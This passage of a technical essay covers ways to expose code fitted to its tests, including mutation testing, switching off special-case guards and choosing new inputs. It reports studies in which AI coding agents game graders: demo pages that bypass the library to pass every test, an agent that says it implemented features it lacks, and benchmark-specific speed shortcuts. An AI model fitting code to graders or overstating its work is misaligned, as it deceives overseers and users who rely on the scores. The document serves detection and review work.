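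As with coverage, the list of surviving mutants is more useful than the percentage, because the tool also mutates the special cases. With 300 stored answers and a fallback of `return 0`, it might change each stored answer once and the 0 once. The tests would kill 300 of the 301 mutants, a score of 99.7%, and the only survivor would be in the fallback.

### Why anyone expects small changes to be enough

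Real faults are not always small, so mutation testing needs an argument for testing only small changes. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) give one in two parts in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*.

The competent programmer hypothesis is that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is correct or close to a correct one. Suppose the program passes all its tests, and the tests kill every close program that behaves differently. By the hypothesis, the original or a program close to it is correct. That correct program passes every test, so the tests haven't killed it, and it must behave the same as the original. The original is therefore correct.

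There are usually far too many programs close to the original to test them all. The coupling effect is the claim that tests which detect simple errors also detect most complex ones. If so, a tester only has to kill the mutants, which are the programs very close to the original.

Version D, the variant from earlier with a special case only for 7, passes all four of its tests with complete coverage. A tool that can add 1 to a variable will change `range(2, n)` to `range(2, n + 1)`, and this mutant also passes all four tests. A reviewer who looks at this nearly correct program has to ask whether the loop should include n, and testing any prime other than 7 will answer that.

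Version B doesn't fit the hypothesis at all, because no small change turns `return 0` into a function that counts primes. Killing the mutants `return 1` and `return -1` doesn't show whether 0 was right. Budd and colleagues call a program that breaks the hypothesis "pathological", and guarantee only that a program that passes is either correct or pathological. They had honest programmers in mind. A stub, a lookup table or a guess at the most likely answer is pathological in their sense, and selection by test score tends to produce such fallbacks.

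The coupling effect has limits too. Budd and colleagues proved a version of it for decision tables, simple programs that list combinations of yes/no conditions and the actions for each. A condition can also be marked "don't care" in a rule, and a mutant changes one such entry to yes or no. A program with 20 conditions and 10 rules has at most 400 mutants, so 400 tests are enough to kill every mutant that can be killed, although there are over a million possible inputs. Under certain assumptions, those tests also distinguish the program from every other table with the same conditions and actions.

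The proof fails without the assumption that each rule leads to a different set of actions. The counterexample has four conditions. One program acts when conditions 1 and 3 have the same answer, and another acts when conditions 2 and 4 do. A set of eight tests kills every mutant of the first program, yet both programs give the same result on all eight. They disagree on other inputs, such as no, no, yes, no. So tests can kill every mutant of a program and still fail to distinguish it from one that follows a different rule.

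### Emptying the whole fallback

Extreme mutation, a cruder form of the method, removes a function's entire body. If the function must return something, the tool makes it return a fixed value. A function is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass without its body.

Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, explain why a tool should try more than one fixed value. Their tool, PseudoSweep, replaces the body of a function that returns a whole number with `return 1` and then with `return 0`, because a single value might happen to be the one the tests expect. If the tests catch one replacement and miss the other, the function is partially tested. (Their counts include these among the pseudo-tested ones.)

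For a single fallback, three replacements are enough: one that crashes, one that returns 0 and one that returns 1. A reviewer who tried only one could draw the wrong conclusion, because the eager `get` hides only wrong numbers and the exception handler hides only crashes.

Pseudo-tested functions, called "methods" in studies of Java programs, are common in ordinary software. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites an analysis of 19 open-source projects in which a median of 10.1% of the methods examined were pseudo-tested. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018) found them in every project it examined, even very well tested ones, at rates from 1% to 46%.

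Maton and colleagues examined 27 Java projects, of which four were large, well-known projects from the Apache Commons collection and 23 were drawn at random from a public repository. They report that 578 of 9,336 methods (6.1%) were pseudo-tested, but the 9,336 include 2,173 methods that no test ran. Among the methods that tests did run, 8% were pseudo-tested, with rates of 7% in the well-known projects and 22% in the random ones. Seven of the random projects had no pseudo-tested methods, some because they were tiny.

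Ordinary mutation testing confirmed that the pseudo-tested methods were poorly tested. The tests killed only 40% of the mutants in them, compared with 82% in the other methods the tests ran.

A function can pass this check and still be poorly tested. Maton and colleagues repeated the experiment by deleting single statements, and found 722 that the tests ran but whose removal made no test fail. Of these, 350 were in methods where deleting the whole body did make a test fail. One was in a decoder that should raise an error on invalid input. The test gave it invalid input and checked the error's type inside an error handler. When the statement that raises the error was deleted, the handler never ran, so the test passed.

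### An unused library behind a perfect score

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), all at Microsoft, used the same kind of replacement to check the work of coding agents. They gave the agent GitHub Copilot CLI a working table component from Microsoft's Fluent UI collection, written for the web framework React, and asked for an equivalent in another framework, Angular. The instructions specified a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other programmers could use in their own pages.

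The grader had 222 browser tests that, for example, clicked a column heading and checked that the rows changed order. The library only runs when a page uses it, so the tests ran against a demo page.

Ma and colleagues ran the agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In another six, it could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. Its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the last six, the instructions left out this warning and some other guidance, and told the agent to finish when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

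Afterwards, Ma and colleagues checked whether the demo page called the library or did the work itself for four features that have to keep track of state: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The table lists the three runs for each combination in order.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Features the demo handled by itself, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
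| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with a warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with a warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Yes, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Yes, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the tests, the agent wrote real but incomplete libraries. When it used the tests, it passed at least 221 of them, but in seven of those eleven runs the demo page contained code that did some of what the library should have done. The run that scored 161 fits this pattern, because the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and it wrote a library with no demo.

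You can't tell from the score whether a demo uses the library or replaces it. The scores of Claude's four clean runs and GPT-5.5's worst runs differ by at most one test.

In 12 cases the library contained apparently working code for a feature, but the demo did not use it. Ma and colleagues tested each case by replacing the library's method with a no-op, which does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run they disabled the library's column resizing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. As a control, they did the same to a Claude run in which the demo did use the library, and 12 of the 29 tests failed. The other 17 passed even though the columns no longer changed width, so a perfect score on those tests is weaker evidence that resizing works than it seems.

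Disabling any of the 12 unused pieces changed no test result. In two further controls, both on keyboard navigation, the number of passing tests dropped from 34 to 19 in one and to 27 in the other.

The demo page corresponds to the special case in `count_primes`, and the library corresponds to the fallback, which is meant to handle every page that nobody has written yet. The no-op shows that the tests don't depend on the library, but not that the library is bad. The runs without access to the tests passed between 67% and 85% of them, which gives a rough idea of how good these models' untested libraries are.

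In another eight cases, the library had no code to track the feature. A mutation tool has nothing to change there, and Ma and colleagues found these gaps by reading the code. One GPT-5.5 run delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library, and the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing among the table features it had implemented.

Some of the agents' notes show how they came to work this way. In one run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Quality also fell in ways the tests didn't measure. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run without access to the grader, and none in the runs with access. Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a correct library would pass them all.

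The researchers made a version of the same mistake. The libraries from the first six runs came without demo pages, so the researchers had to write the pages. One page included navigation behaviour that the library lacked, which raised the score from 148 to 170 until they noticed and removed it.

The evidence comes from one task and one agent program with two models, so it can't show how common the problem is. The tests also required a demo page, which may have drawn the agent's attention away from the library. But neither limitation changes what the no-op results show about a particular program. Anyone who suspects that graded code bypasses its general part can run the same check with little effort.

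### A wrong fallback that passes the check

Mutation testing misses the fault in the Claude Code program that prints 0 for every larger input. When a tool changes the 0 to 1, any test that reaches the line and expects 0 fails. That kills the mutant, so the line looks well tested.

This will happen every time, because if the program passes all its tests, every test that reaches `print(0)` has 0 as its expected output, and one such test kills any mutant that prints a different number. Here the mutation result adds no information beyond coverage, and both checks give a wrong program a good result.

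A stub can get a higher mutation score than correct code because it has so little code to mutate. Suppose the grader of `count_primes` adds a test for n = 1, where the right answer is 0. Version A, which is correct, and version B, the stub, both pass. The new test kills the only mutant of B's fallback, which returns 1 instead of 0, so B scores 100%. It kills only one of A's four mutants in the earlier table, the one with `n + 2`, so A scores 25%.

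This is because a mutation score compares the tests with the code as it stands. A killed mutant shows that the tests depend on the mutated code, and the tests for 1 and for larger n do depend on the 0. The tool can't check whether the code is right for other inputs, because it doesn't have the specification.

### Survivors that don't matter

SQLite's developers run mutation tests on compiled code, where a branch is an instruction that either jumps to another place in the program or continues to the next instruction. A script replaces one branch at a time with an instruction that always jumps or one that does nothing, then checks that some test fails. This covers guards too, since a guard that always jumps sends every input the same way. If no test fails, the developers conclude that either the branch is unnecessary or the tests don't check it properly.

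They illustrate a third possibility with a hash function. To find a table by name quickly, SQLite turns each name into a number and groups the names by that number. One mutant of the function returns 0 for every name, so all the names land in one group. Searching that group takes a little longer but always gives the right answer, so no test of SQLite's answers can kill the mutant. The mutant is in effect a stub like version B, but it does almost no harm here.

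The developers mark such branches with a comment that makes the script skip them. In graded code, the grader's owner should strip comments like these before the run, as with the comments that hide lines from a coverage tool.

Equivalent mutants turn up even in simple code. The helper `is_prime(k)` tries every divisor from 2 to k − 1. A mutant that stops at k − 2 gives the same answer for every k, because every composite k has a divisor between 2 and k − 2. Similarly, the security company Trail of Bits notes in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* that "greater than 0" and "not equal to 0" mean the same for a number that can't be negative.

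No general method can identify all equivalent mutants. Budd and colleagues show this by supposing that a program could always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. You could then tell whether a mutant is equivalent by checking whether it survives those tests. But for most programming languages, deciding whether two programs are equivalent is impossible, so no program can always produce such tests.

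People therefore have to sort the survivors by hand. Maton and colleagues checked 119 deleted statements that their tool had flagged. Four of the deletions changed nothing, 12 affected only tasks such as logging, and 11 were mistakes by the tool. The other 92, about three quarters of the sample, revealed real gaps in the tests.

Surviving mutants are easier to sort when no test reaches the fallback. If the specification allows any input that reaches the fallback, a mutant that returns a different answer for that input isn't equivalent, and its survival shows a gap in the grading tests. In `count_primes`, every whole number except 10, 100 and 1000 is such an input.

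### Cost

Every mutant may need a full run of the tests. Trail of Bits gives the example of a five-minute test suite and 1,000 mutants, which would take 83 hours.

Mutation testing can save time by making the biggest changes first. The company's earlier tool, slither-mutate, starts by replacing a statement with one that stops the program with an error. If that mutant survives, the tests probably never ran the line, and the tool skips the smaller changes to it. Otherwise, it tries removing the line, then swapping individual operators. If no test gets past the guard to the fallback, the first mutant survives and the tool can move on.

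Deleting statements instead of altering them also reduces the number of mutants. Maton and colleagues cite an experiment in which the deletion set was 81% smaller than the full set, and tests that killed every deletion mutant killed 92% of the full set on average.

Other steps add to the running time. A mutant can loop forever, so the tool needs a time limit. Some tests fail at random, which would look like a killed mutant, so PseudoSweep first runs every test three times and leaves out those whose results vary.

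None of this matters for a program the size of `count_primes`. Even for a large program, checking whether the tests depend on one fallback takes only three extra runs of the grader. The 83 hours are for checking everything, which makes sense for a database library but rarely for a single piece of graded work.

### Mutants and real faults

Tools generate mutants, so a test suite that kills them might still miss the faults programmers make. According to the research project *Experimental Analysis of the Coupling Effect Hypothesis in Software Testing*, mutation testing is not a reliable way to decide whether a program has been tested thoroughly if the coupling effect doesn't hold for real systems.

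Experiments on particular classes of faults have supported the coupling effect. Results for real bugs are harder to interpret, partly because larger test suites catch both more mutants and more bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes met the same problem with coverage. Standard mutation operators also leave gaps. Maton and colleagues report that common Java tools don't usually mutate the statements that raise an error or leave a loop early. They also cite a finding by Just and others that deleting a statement resembles a real fault, but that imitating the fault properly needs a stronger operator than the tools offered.

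Trail of Bits reports that mutation testing led it to a serious flaw in Arkis, a financial protocol, that would have let attackers drain its funds. It says coverage figures had not revealed the flaw. The company sells security reviews, so it has reason to publicise such a case, but the flaw was in real code.

Not knowing what real faults look like is less of a problem for fallbacks than it is in general. If every mutant of a fallback survives, from a changed digit to a missing body, the tests would miss nearly any wrong answer there, whether or not the mutants resemble real mistakes. Resemblance to real mistakes matters when the tests kill most of the mutants and someone wants to treat that as evidence that the code is correct.

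### Mutation testing for AI-written code

Several recent systems use mutants to improve the tests that language models write. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had one model, the Tester, write tests for a Python module. A mutation tool listed the mutants that survived, and a second model, the Critic, wrote tests to kill them. The cycle stopped after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants.

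The main experiment covered four modules with five sets of starting tests each. When Claude Sonnet 5 was both Tester and Critic, the Critic killed 78% of the surviving mutants on average, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. Otterson fixed the starting tests in advance because a model's first attempt varies widely. In five attempts on one module, the same Tester had killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants.

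An OpenAI model did better as the Critic by about 18 percentage points, though a single run accounted for much of the difference. An earlier analysis had found a very large effect from using a second company's model, but almost all of it was an error caused by a limit on output length that cut off one model's replies.

These results are about tests for code that is assumed to be correct, so Otterson discards any generated test that fails on the original program. But graded code may be wrong. Suppose the Critic has to kill the mutant of version D that includes n in the loop. The correct test expects `count_primes(11)` to be 5, but version D returns 4, so the filter discards the test. A test that expects 4 passes on D and kills the mutant, so the filter keeps it. The mutation score rises, and the suite now rejects the correct program.

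Trail of Bits also warns that an agent may copy a bug into the tests. If no test fails when "priority at least 2" becomes "priority above 2", the agent can write a test for the current behaviour at exactly 2, but that behaviour may be wrong. The company has released two tools, MuTON and mewt, which store every mutant and result in a database agents can search. It claims, without giving data, that an agent reviewing the filtered results delivers 80% of the insights for 1% of the manual work. It thinks agents writing tests should stop and ask for outside confirmation when the intended behaviour is unclear. For `count_primes(11)`, that confirmation is easy to get, because anyone can list the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11.

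## Running the graded tests with the special cases switched off

Mutation testing changes the fallback to see whether any grading tests fail. The same tests can also check the fallback directly if someone switches off the special cases. The tests already contain the right answers for 10, 100 and 1000, inputs that the special cases have always handled instead of the fallback.

### The procedure

A reviewer makes a copy of the program and finds its guards. She forces each guard to false, so that every input goes to the fallback, then reruns the grading tests and compares the results with those of the normal run. In `count_primes` this means changing one line:

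```python
def count_primes(n):
    if False:                  # was: if n in STORED
        return STORED[n]
    return fallback(n)
```

| Version | n = 10 (right: 4) | n = 100 (right: 25) | n = 1000 (right: 168) | Score with guard | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 25 | 168 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 500 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| D | 4 | 25 | 168 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

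The stub and the crude guess lose all their marks. Version D keeps its marks because none of the three test inputs is prime.

With the guard off, P(x) = G(x) for every x, so the score depends only on the fallback. If the program still passes, the reviewer who thought A 70% likely and the three bad versions equally likely becomes about 88% confident in A. A hidden test for n = 50 would raise her confidence by the same amount, but someone would have to write it and work out the right answer.

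With the special cases switched off, every test that a stored answer used to satisfy now tests the fallback, so storing more answers no longer hides a wrong fallback.

The check works best when the author added a special case to make a failing test pass. In the variant of version D with a special case for 7, forcing `n == 7` to false makes the function return 3 instead of 4 for that input, and the score drops from 4 of 4 to 3 of 4.

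The other arrangements need slightly different changes. In the one-line arrangement, the reviewer replaces `STORED.get(n, fallback(n))` with `fallback(n)`. In the arrangement with an exception handler, the reviewer deletes the handler so that any error reaches the grader. After these changes, a given fallback gets the same score in all three arrangements.

### Finding the guards

In a large program, finding the guards is most of the work. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes an automated audit of AI-written code. As part of the audit, an AI agent lists the numbers and strings in the submitted code and in the tests, then examines any that appear in both. A shared 0 or standard error message is usually harmless, but a shared value that is an exact expected output is suspicious.

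This search would find the table in `count_primes` but miss a guard such as `n < 1500`, which sends all three tests to a special case without mentioning any of their values. A coverage record of which tests ran each line can help find such guards.

If there are several guards, the reviewer should first switch them all off together, because switching off only one table may change nothing if a second table holds the same answers. The reviewer should then switch them off one at a time to see which guard each test depended on. These runs matter because, as Gabor and colleagues found, agents often combine a general algorithm with hacks, and such programs can pass many of the held-out tests.

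### A mutant that should survive

Forcing a special case's guard to false creates a mutant, and many mutation tools do this routinely. Testers normally use mutants to judge the tests, assuming the code is correct, so a surviving mutant suggests that the tests are too weak. A reviewer checking a fallback instead assumes that the tests are correct and uses them to judge the fallback, so a surviving mutant is a good sign.

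If a special case only saves time, removing it changes no answers, so the code should still pass every test that checks answers. If the code fails one, the special case was supplying an answer that the fallback doesn't give.

An ordinary mutation report would therefore make the wrong program look better. The tests kill version B's guard mutant, which raises B's mutation score. Version A's guard mutant survives, so the tool reports either a gap in the tests or an unnecessary branch. In A the branch is unnecessary, since its author could delete the table and lose only a little speed.

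### SQLite's optimisation switch

Database developers have long used a check of this kind. SQLite has many optimisations, which are quicker ways of finding the same rows, and a testing control can turn selected ones off while the program runs. SQLite's developers run a whole test suite with the optimisations on, then again with them off, and verify that the output is the same.

Runs with the special cases switched off leave out tests that count disk accesses, sort operations or other steps to confirm that an optimisation reduces the work, because those tests fail when it is off. Most tests check only the answer and can run with the optimisation on or off.

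The practice goes back at least to SQLite's *Check-in* (2010), a recorded source code change that added a suite called `no_optimization`, which reruns 21 existing test files with every optimisation disabled. SQLite's later *fuzzinvariants.c* applies the idea to random testing. It checks that related queries give consistent results, and runs every third check with the optimisations off.

SQLite's developers use the comparison to find errors in the optimisations, so they treat the plain route as the reference. In graded code, the special cases are known to give the expected answers on the tests, and the plain route is the one in doubt. The comparison shows only that the two routes give different answers, so the expected answers in the tests are needed to tell which one is wrong.

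Rigger and Su (2020) make the same comparison without a switch. They rewrite a query into one that should give the same result but that the database system is not expected to optimise. In one of their examples, a bug in an SQLite optimisation wrongly left out a record.

Even in SQLite, switching off an optimisation can make a working query fail. Wang Ke (2021), in *No query solution when an optimization is off*, reported a query that returned 0 normally and an error with one optimisation off. The query also required SQLite to use a particular index, which may have been impossible without the optimisation. In that case, the error would be little evidence of whether SQLite computes correct answers without it.

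### Failures that do not show a bad fallback

If a test fails with the special cases switched off, at least one of them was needed to pass the test and not just to save time, which is sometimes intended.

#### The base case of a recursion

A recursive function calls itself on smaller inputs until it reaches a base case, which it answers directly. Here is a recursive `count_primes` with a table in front:

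```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n in STORED:            # stored answers
        return STORED[n]
    if n < 2:                  # base case
        return 0
    return count_primes(n - 1) + is_prime(n)
```

If the reviewer forces both conditions to false, the function calls itself with smaller and smaller numbers, into the negatives, until Python stops it. Every test fails with the same recursion error, even though the general rule is correct. An identical error on every test is a good sign that she has switched off a base case.

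She should restore `n < 2` and leave the table off. The tests for 10 and 100 then pass, and the test for 1000 fails at Python's recursion limit. This failure comes from a real fault, since the program as delivered also breaks at n = 5000.

Another option, suggested by a debugging method called predicate switching, is to reverse a condition only once. In *Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching*, Zhang, Gupta and Gupta (2006) rerun a failing program many times, each time reversing the outcome of one evaluation of one condition, until the program gives the right output. Some reversal removed the failure for 15 of the 20 faults they studied. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) notes that a mutation would instead change every evaluation of the condition.

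Reversing only the first evaluation is reasonable for a base case, because later calls can still stop normally, but it is wrong for a table. If the reviewer switches off `n in STORED` only for the first call with n = 1000, the function recurses down to 100 and reads 25 from the table. The test then passes without exposing the recursion fault.

Some programs keep the base case in the same table as the test answers, for example by storing 0 for n = 1. The reviewer can then delete only the rows for 10, 100 and 1000.

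#### Behaviour that the specification requires

Suppose the specification requires `count_primes` to raise an error for negative numbers, and a guard does this. With that guard switched off, version A returns 0 for −5 and fails the test, although it counts primes correctly.

The reviewer can look for a sentence in the specification that covers the failing input. If there is one, the guard implements part of the task and she should switch it back on. The specification doesn't treat 10 differently from 11, so she has no such reason to restore the table.

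#### A fallback designed for large inputs

Some methods work only above a certain size. This one counts 2, 3 and 5 in advance and then looks for primes from 7 upwards:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    if n < 5:
        return [0, 0, 1, 2, 2][n]
    return 3 + sum(1 for k in range(7, n + 1) if is_prime(k))
```

The function is correct for every n from 0 upwards, but with the guard off it returns 3 instead of 2 for n = 4. Only inputs below 5 fail, because the method assumes that 2, 3 and 5 are all in range. The tests for 10, 100 and 1000 still pass and count as evidence for the fallback.

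The Claude Code program that prints 0 whenever n is above 3 fails in a similar pattern. With its guard off, it prints 0 for small inputs too and fails every small test whose expected answer isn't 0. Its author could say that the 0 was only meant for large inputs, but here nothing in the problem makes the answer 0 once n passes 3. The failures on small inputs don't prove the fallback wrong, but they should lead the reviewer to check the line that prints 0, which mutation testing had passed as well tested.

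Sometimes every test uses an input that the special case handles. The version that counts exactly up to 1000 and approximates above it returns 4, 22 and 145 with the exact count switched off, so it passes 1 of 3 tests. These results don't measure its accuracy above 1000. But the approximation is off by 3 at 100 and by 23 at 1000, so its error seems to grow with the input, though only a test above 1000 can confirm that.

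The check fails in the opposite case, when only very large inputs have a special case. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to make a program faster and added a shortcut for inputs as large as those in the timed runs. The correctness tests used smaller inputs and never took the shortcut, so switching it off would not change their results. A coverage report would show that the shortcut's condition was never true in these tests.

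#### A correct but slow fallback

Suppose the grader also tests n = 1,000,000 and the table holds the right answer, 78,498. With the guard off, Version A needs about 38 billion divisions to compute it. That would probably take half an hour or more in Python, so the test fails under a six-second limit.

The reviewer should record a timeout separately from a wrong answer. She can rerun the test with a much longer limit. If the fallback then returns 78,498, it is correct but slow. If it still hasn't finished, she can't tell whether it is slow or stuck in an endless loop, and the tests with smaller inputs are her best evidence.

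Slowness matters for some tasks, including the many contest problems that specify a time limit. A fallback that is too slow for n = 1,000,000 will also be too slow for n = 999,999, which the table doesn't contain, so the program fails under such a limit.

#### A faulty test

A test's expected answer may be wrong, as in the test where the expected result of `is_prime(7)` is `False`. If the author passed that test by putting a special case in front of a correct function, the function will fail the test when the special case is switched off. The reviewer should work out the right answer independently before blaming the fallback.

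### Special cases that are hard to isolate

The procedure needs a guard to switch off, and some programs are fitted to their tests without having one:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    return round(4 + 7*(n - 10)/30 - 67*(n - 10)*(n - 100)/891000)
```

This formula's curve passes exactly through the three test points, so it returns 4, 25 and 168 for n = 10, 100 and 1000. For 50 it returns 13 instead of 15, and for 10,000 it returns −5102. Such a curve exists for any three points, and longer formulas can fit more. The function has no table and no branches, so the tests cover all of it and the reviewer has nothing to switch off. A search for numbers that appear in both the code and the tests would find 4, 10 and 100, but these are common enough that she might ignore them.

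Models that write code don't usually go this far, but the tests do shape their general code. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) compared programs that language models wrote with and without seeing the tests. In one task, models that saw the tests wrote code that treated local files as file URLs (addresses that begin with `file://`) and handled only that case. The general code is itself too narrow, so no branch separates the tested inputs from the rest.

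Special cases written to speed up software are difficult to remove for other reasons. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) asked language models to make real programs faster and measured the results on sample workloads. Some of the resulting code relied on the exact array shapes or data types in the workload. Some shortcuts depended on attributes attached to objects at runtime, and some changes replaced a shared library function for the entire program. One agent made a data-processing operation return its input unchanged.

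Code like this has no single condition that the reviewer can force to false. She may have to clear stored results, restore library functions and remove attributes in several files, and she can introduce faults while doing so. But a task of this kind starts from a working program, so the code from before the change can serve as the version without special cases. She can run it and the new code on the same inputs.

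Other programs have no general code behind their special cases. The table-based C compiler that Zhao and colleagues describe can't compile anything with its lookup switched off, so it would fail every visible test. The result is harder to interpret for their database program, which has a separate handler for each feature. Switching off the grouping handler makes the grouping tests fail, but removing the grouping code from a well-built database would do the same. The program's fault is the missing connections between its handlers, which this check doesn't reveal.

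### Use on AI-written code

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a use of this check on AI-written code. Ma and colleagues did something similar when they disabled the general library in an agent's work to see whether any test failed. The check described here would instead disable the demo page's own code, so that the page had to rely on the library.

The audit by Yao and colleagues has most of the parts needed to run the graded tests with the special cases switched off. It measures branch coverage, runs mutation tools, and tells the agent to look for special cases with a "generic-but-wrong fallback". When the agent suspects one, it is told to leave the branch in place, change the special-cased input slightly, and see what the program does. The mutation tools may well produce a mutant with the special case switched off, but the agent is told to treat surviving mutants as usual,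 as signs of behaviour that the tests don't check.

Yao and colleagues needed the check less because their benchmarks come with reference solutions, which can confirm the expected answer of any new test. They audited 4,487 submissions that had passed the benchmarks' own tests and found that 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task. That figure includes every kind of fault, so it doesn't show how many were bad fallbacks behind special cases.

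Switching off the special cases is probably most useful to someone who has only the program and its visible tests. It takes one extra run of the grader for each combination of guards, plus the time to find the guards. Nobody seems to have measured how often it would catch a bad fallback in real submissions, or how often it would wrongly flag a legitimate special case.

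## Testing the fallback on new inputs

Version D loses no marks when the special cases are switched off, because none of the three tests uses a prime. Rerunning those tests in other ways wouldn't expose its faulty fallback either. A tester needs a new input, such as 11, that the guard sends to the fallback and the fallback gets wrong.

### How likely a new test is to expose a bad fallback

Suppose a tester draws inputs at random and knows the right answer for each. Let q be the probability that an input reaches the fallback, and t the share of those inputs on which the fallback is wrong. One test exposes the fallback with probability qt and misses it with probability 1 − qt. If the tester draws k inputs independently, they all miss with probability (1 − qt)ᵏ, so

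P(at least one test exposes the fallback) = 1 − (1 − qt)ᵏ

If a program's special cases handle 99% of the inputs the tester is likely to draw, and its fallback is wrong on half of the rest, then q = 0.01 and t = 0.5. On average only one test in a hundred reaches the fallback, so ten tests have only about a 5% chance of exposing it.

Version D's fallback is easy to reach but wrong less often. If the tester draws n evenly from 1 to 1000, nearly every draw reaches it, and 168 of those numbers are prime. So qt = 0.168, and 17 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one prime.

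| Situation | q | t | Chance with 10 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special cases take 99% of inputs | 0.01 | 0.5 | 5% | 598 |
| Same program, every test aimed at the fallback | 1 | 0.5 | 99.9% | 5 |
| Version D, n from 1 to 1000 | about 1 | 0.168 | 84% | 17 |
| Version D, n from 1 to 10,000 | about 1 | 0.123 | 73% | 23 |

Choosing test inputs that reach the fallback cuts the number of tests needed from 598 to 5, and it requires only reading the guard. The last row is worse than the one above it because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

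The formula also replaces the reviewer's earlier assumption that a bad fallback has a one-in-ten chance of passing a hidden test. Version D passes a single test on a random input from 1 to 1000 about 83% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence that the fallback is correct rather than Version D, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Version D passes 17 such tests only 4.4% of the time, so 17 passes raise the ratio to about 23.

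### What a run of passes allows a tester to claim

Usually the tester doesn't know t. She has only a run of passes and wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. A program that fails on a share p of inputs passes k random tests with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/k, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So after k passes with no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/k. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is 1% after 300 passes and 0.1% after 3000.

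That limit applies to the whole program, though. If only one input in a hundred reaches the fallback, about three of the 300 passes tested it. The program's failure rate is qt, so when q = 0.01, a 1% limit on qt allows t to be as high as 100%, meaning the fallback could always be wrong.

Only the tests that reached the fallback should count, and a coverage tool can identify them. If m tests reached it and all passed, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate t is about 3/m. This approximation is rough when m is small. For three passes it gives 100%, while the exact limit is 63%.

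The claim also depends on how the tester chose the inputs. They have to be drawn at random from the inputs that matter to users, and the author must not have seen them. The tester should decide how many to run before starting. If the author fixes a failure and the tester reruns the same tests, the count of passes restarts at zero, because the program now fits those tests. In EvilGenie, the held-out tests were a random sample of the original ones, and three programs without a general solution passed them all.

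Random tests can miss a rare fault even when the input limit is well chosen. If the fallback were wrong only for n = 11, each random draw from 1 to 1000 would have a one in a thousand chance of exposing the fault, and the tester would need about 3000 draws for a 95% chance. Testing every number from 1 to 1000 takes a third as many calls and is certain to find it.

### Choosing inputs from the guard

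Testing `count_primes` can start with inputs just outside the special cases, which an author who fitted the code to the tests is least likely to have checked.

| n | Right answer | Version B | Version C | Version D | Exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | B |
| 11 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | B and D |
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 5 | B and C |
| 101 | 26 | 0 | 50 | 25 | B, C and D |
| 1001 | 168 | 0 | 500 | 168 | B and C |

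Version C gets n = 11 right by luck, since half of 11, rounded down, is the number of primes up to 11. Version D gets n = 12 right because 12 is not prime. Testing both 11 and 12 exposes all three bad versions, as does testing 101 alone, but testing only 9 and 1001 would miss D.

When the guard is a threshold, the best test inputs are just on either side of it. For example, the version that switches to an approximation above 1000 is right for n = 1000 and wrong for n = 1001.

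Testing neighbouring inputs doesn't always expose a wrong fallback. The variant of version D with a special case for 7 is right for both 6 and 8, so the tester has to try other primes, such as 5 or 11. Reading the fallback also helps her choose inputs. If it always returns 0, she should pick an input whose right answer is something else. That would have exposed the Claude Code program that prints 0 for every larger input, provided she could work out a right answer that wasn't 0.

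Random inputs are still worth adding, because a fault can lie far from any guard. For example, the recursive fallback is correct for n = 900 but crashes at n = 5000. Drawing a few numbers of each size (tens, hundreds, thousands) finds faults like this more reliably than drawing evenly from the whole range.

### Where the right answers come from

Every new test needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the right output or whether an output is acceptable. Listing the primes by hand is easy for n = 11 but impractical for n = 5000. Testers call the difficulty of finding an oracle the oracle problem.

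A slow program that is obviously correct makes a good oracle for testing a faster one. Version A is too slow for n = 1,000,000, but it handles numbers up to a few thousand easily. A tester can run both programs on the same inputs and look for differences, a method called differential testing. This method can't check inputs too large for the slow program.

Benchmarks usually come with a reference solution that can serve as the oracle, but it may be wrong too. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* describes EvalPlus, a system that adds tests to existing benchmarks. While building it, the researchers rewrote all 164 reference solutions in HumanEval, compared them with the originals, and found 18 defects: ten solutions with faulty logic, five that missed an edge case such as an empty list, and three that were too slow. One solution for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because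 of a missing pair of brackets, and none of HumanEval's own tests had caught the error.

Another option is to trust an answer when several independent programs agree on it. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, had a model write programs that generate inputs for contest problems, and kept only the inputs on which the human solutions agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence when the programs share a mistake, and people often make the same mistakes on edge cases.

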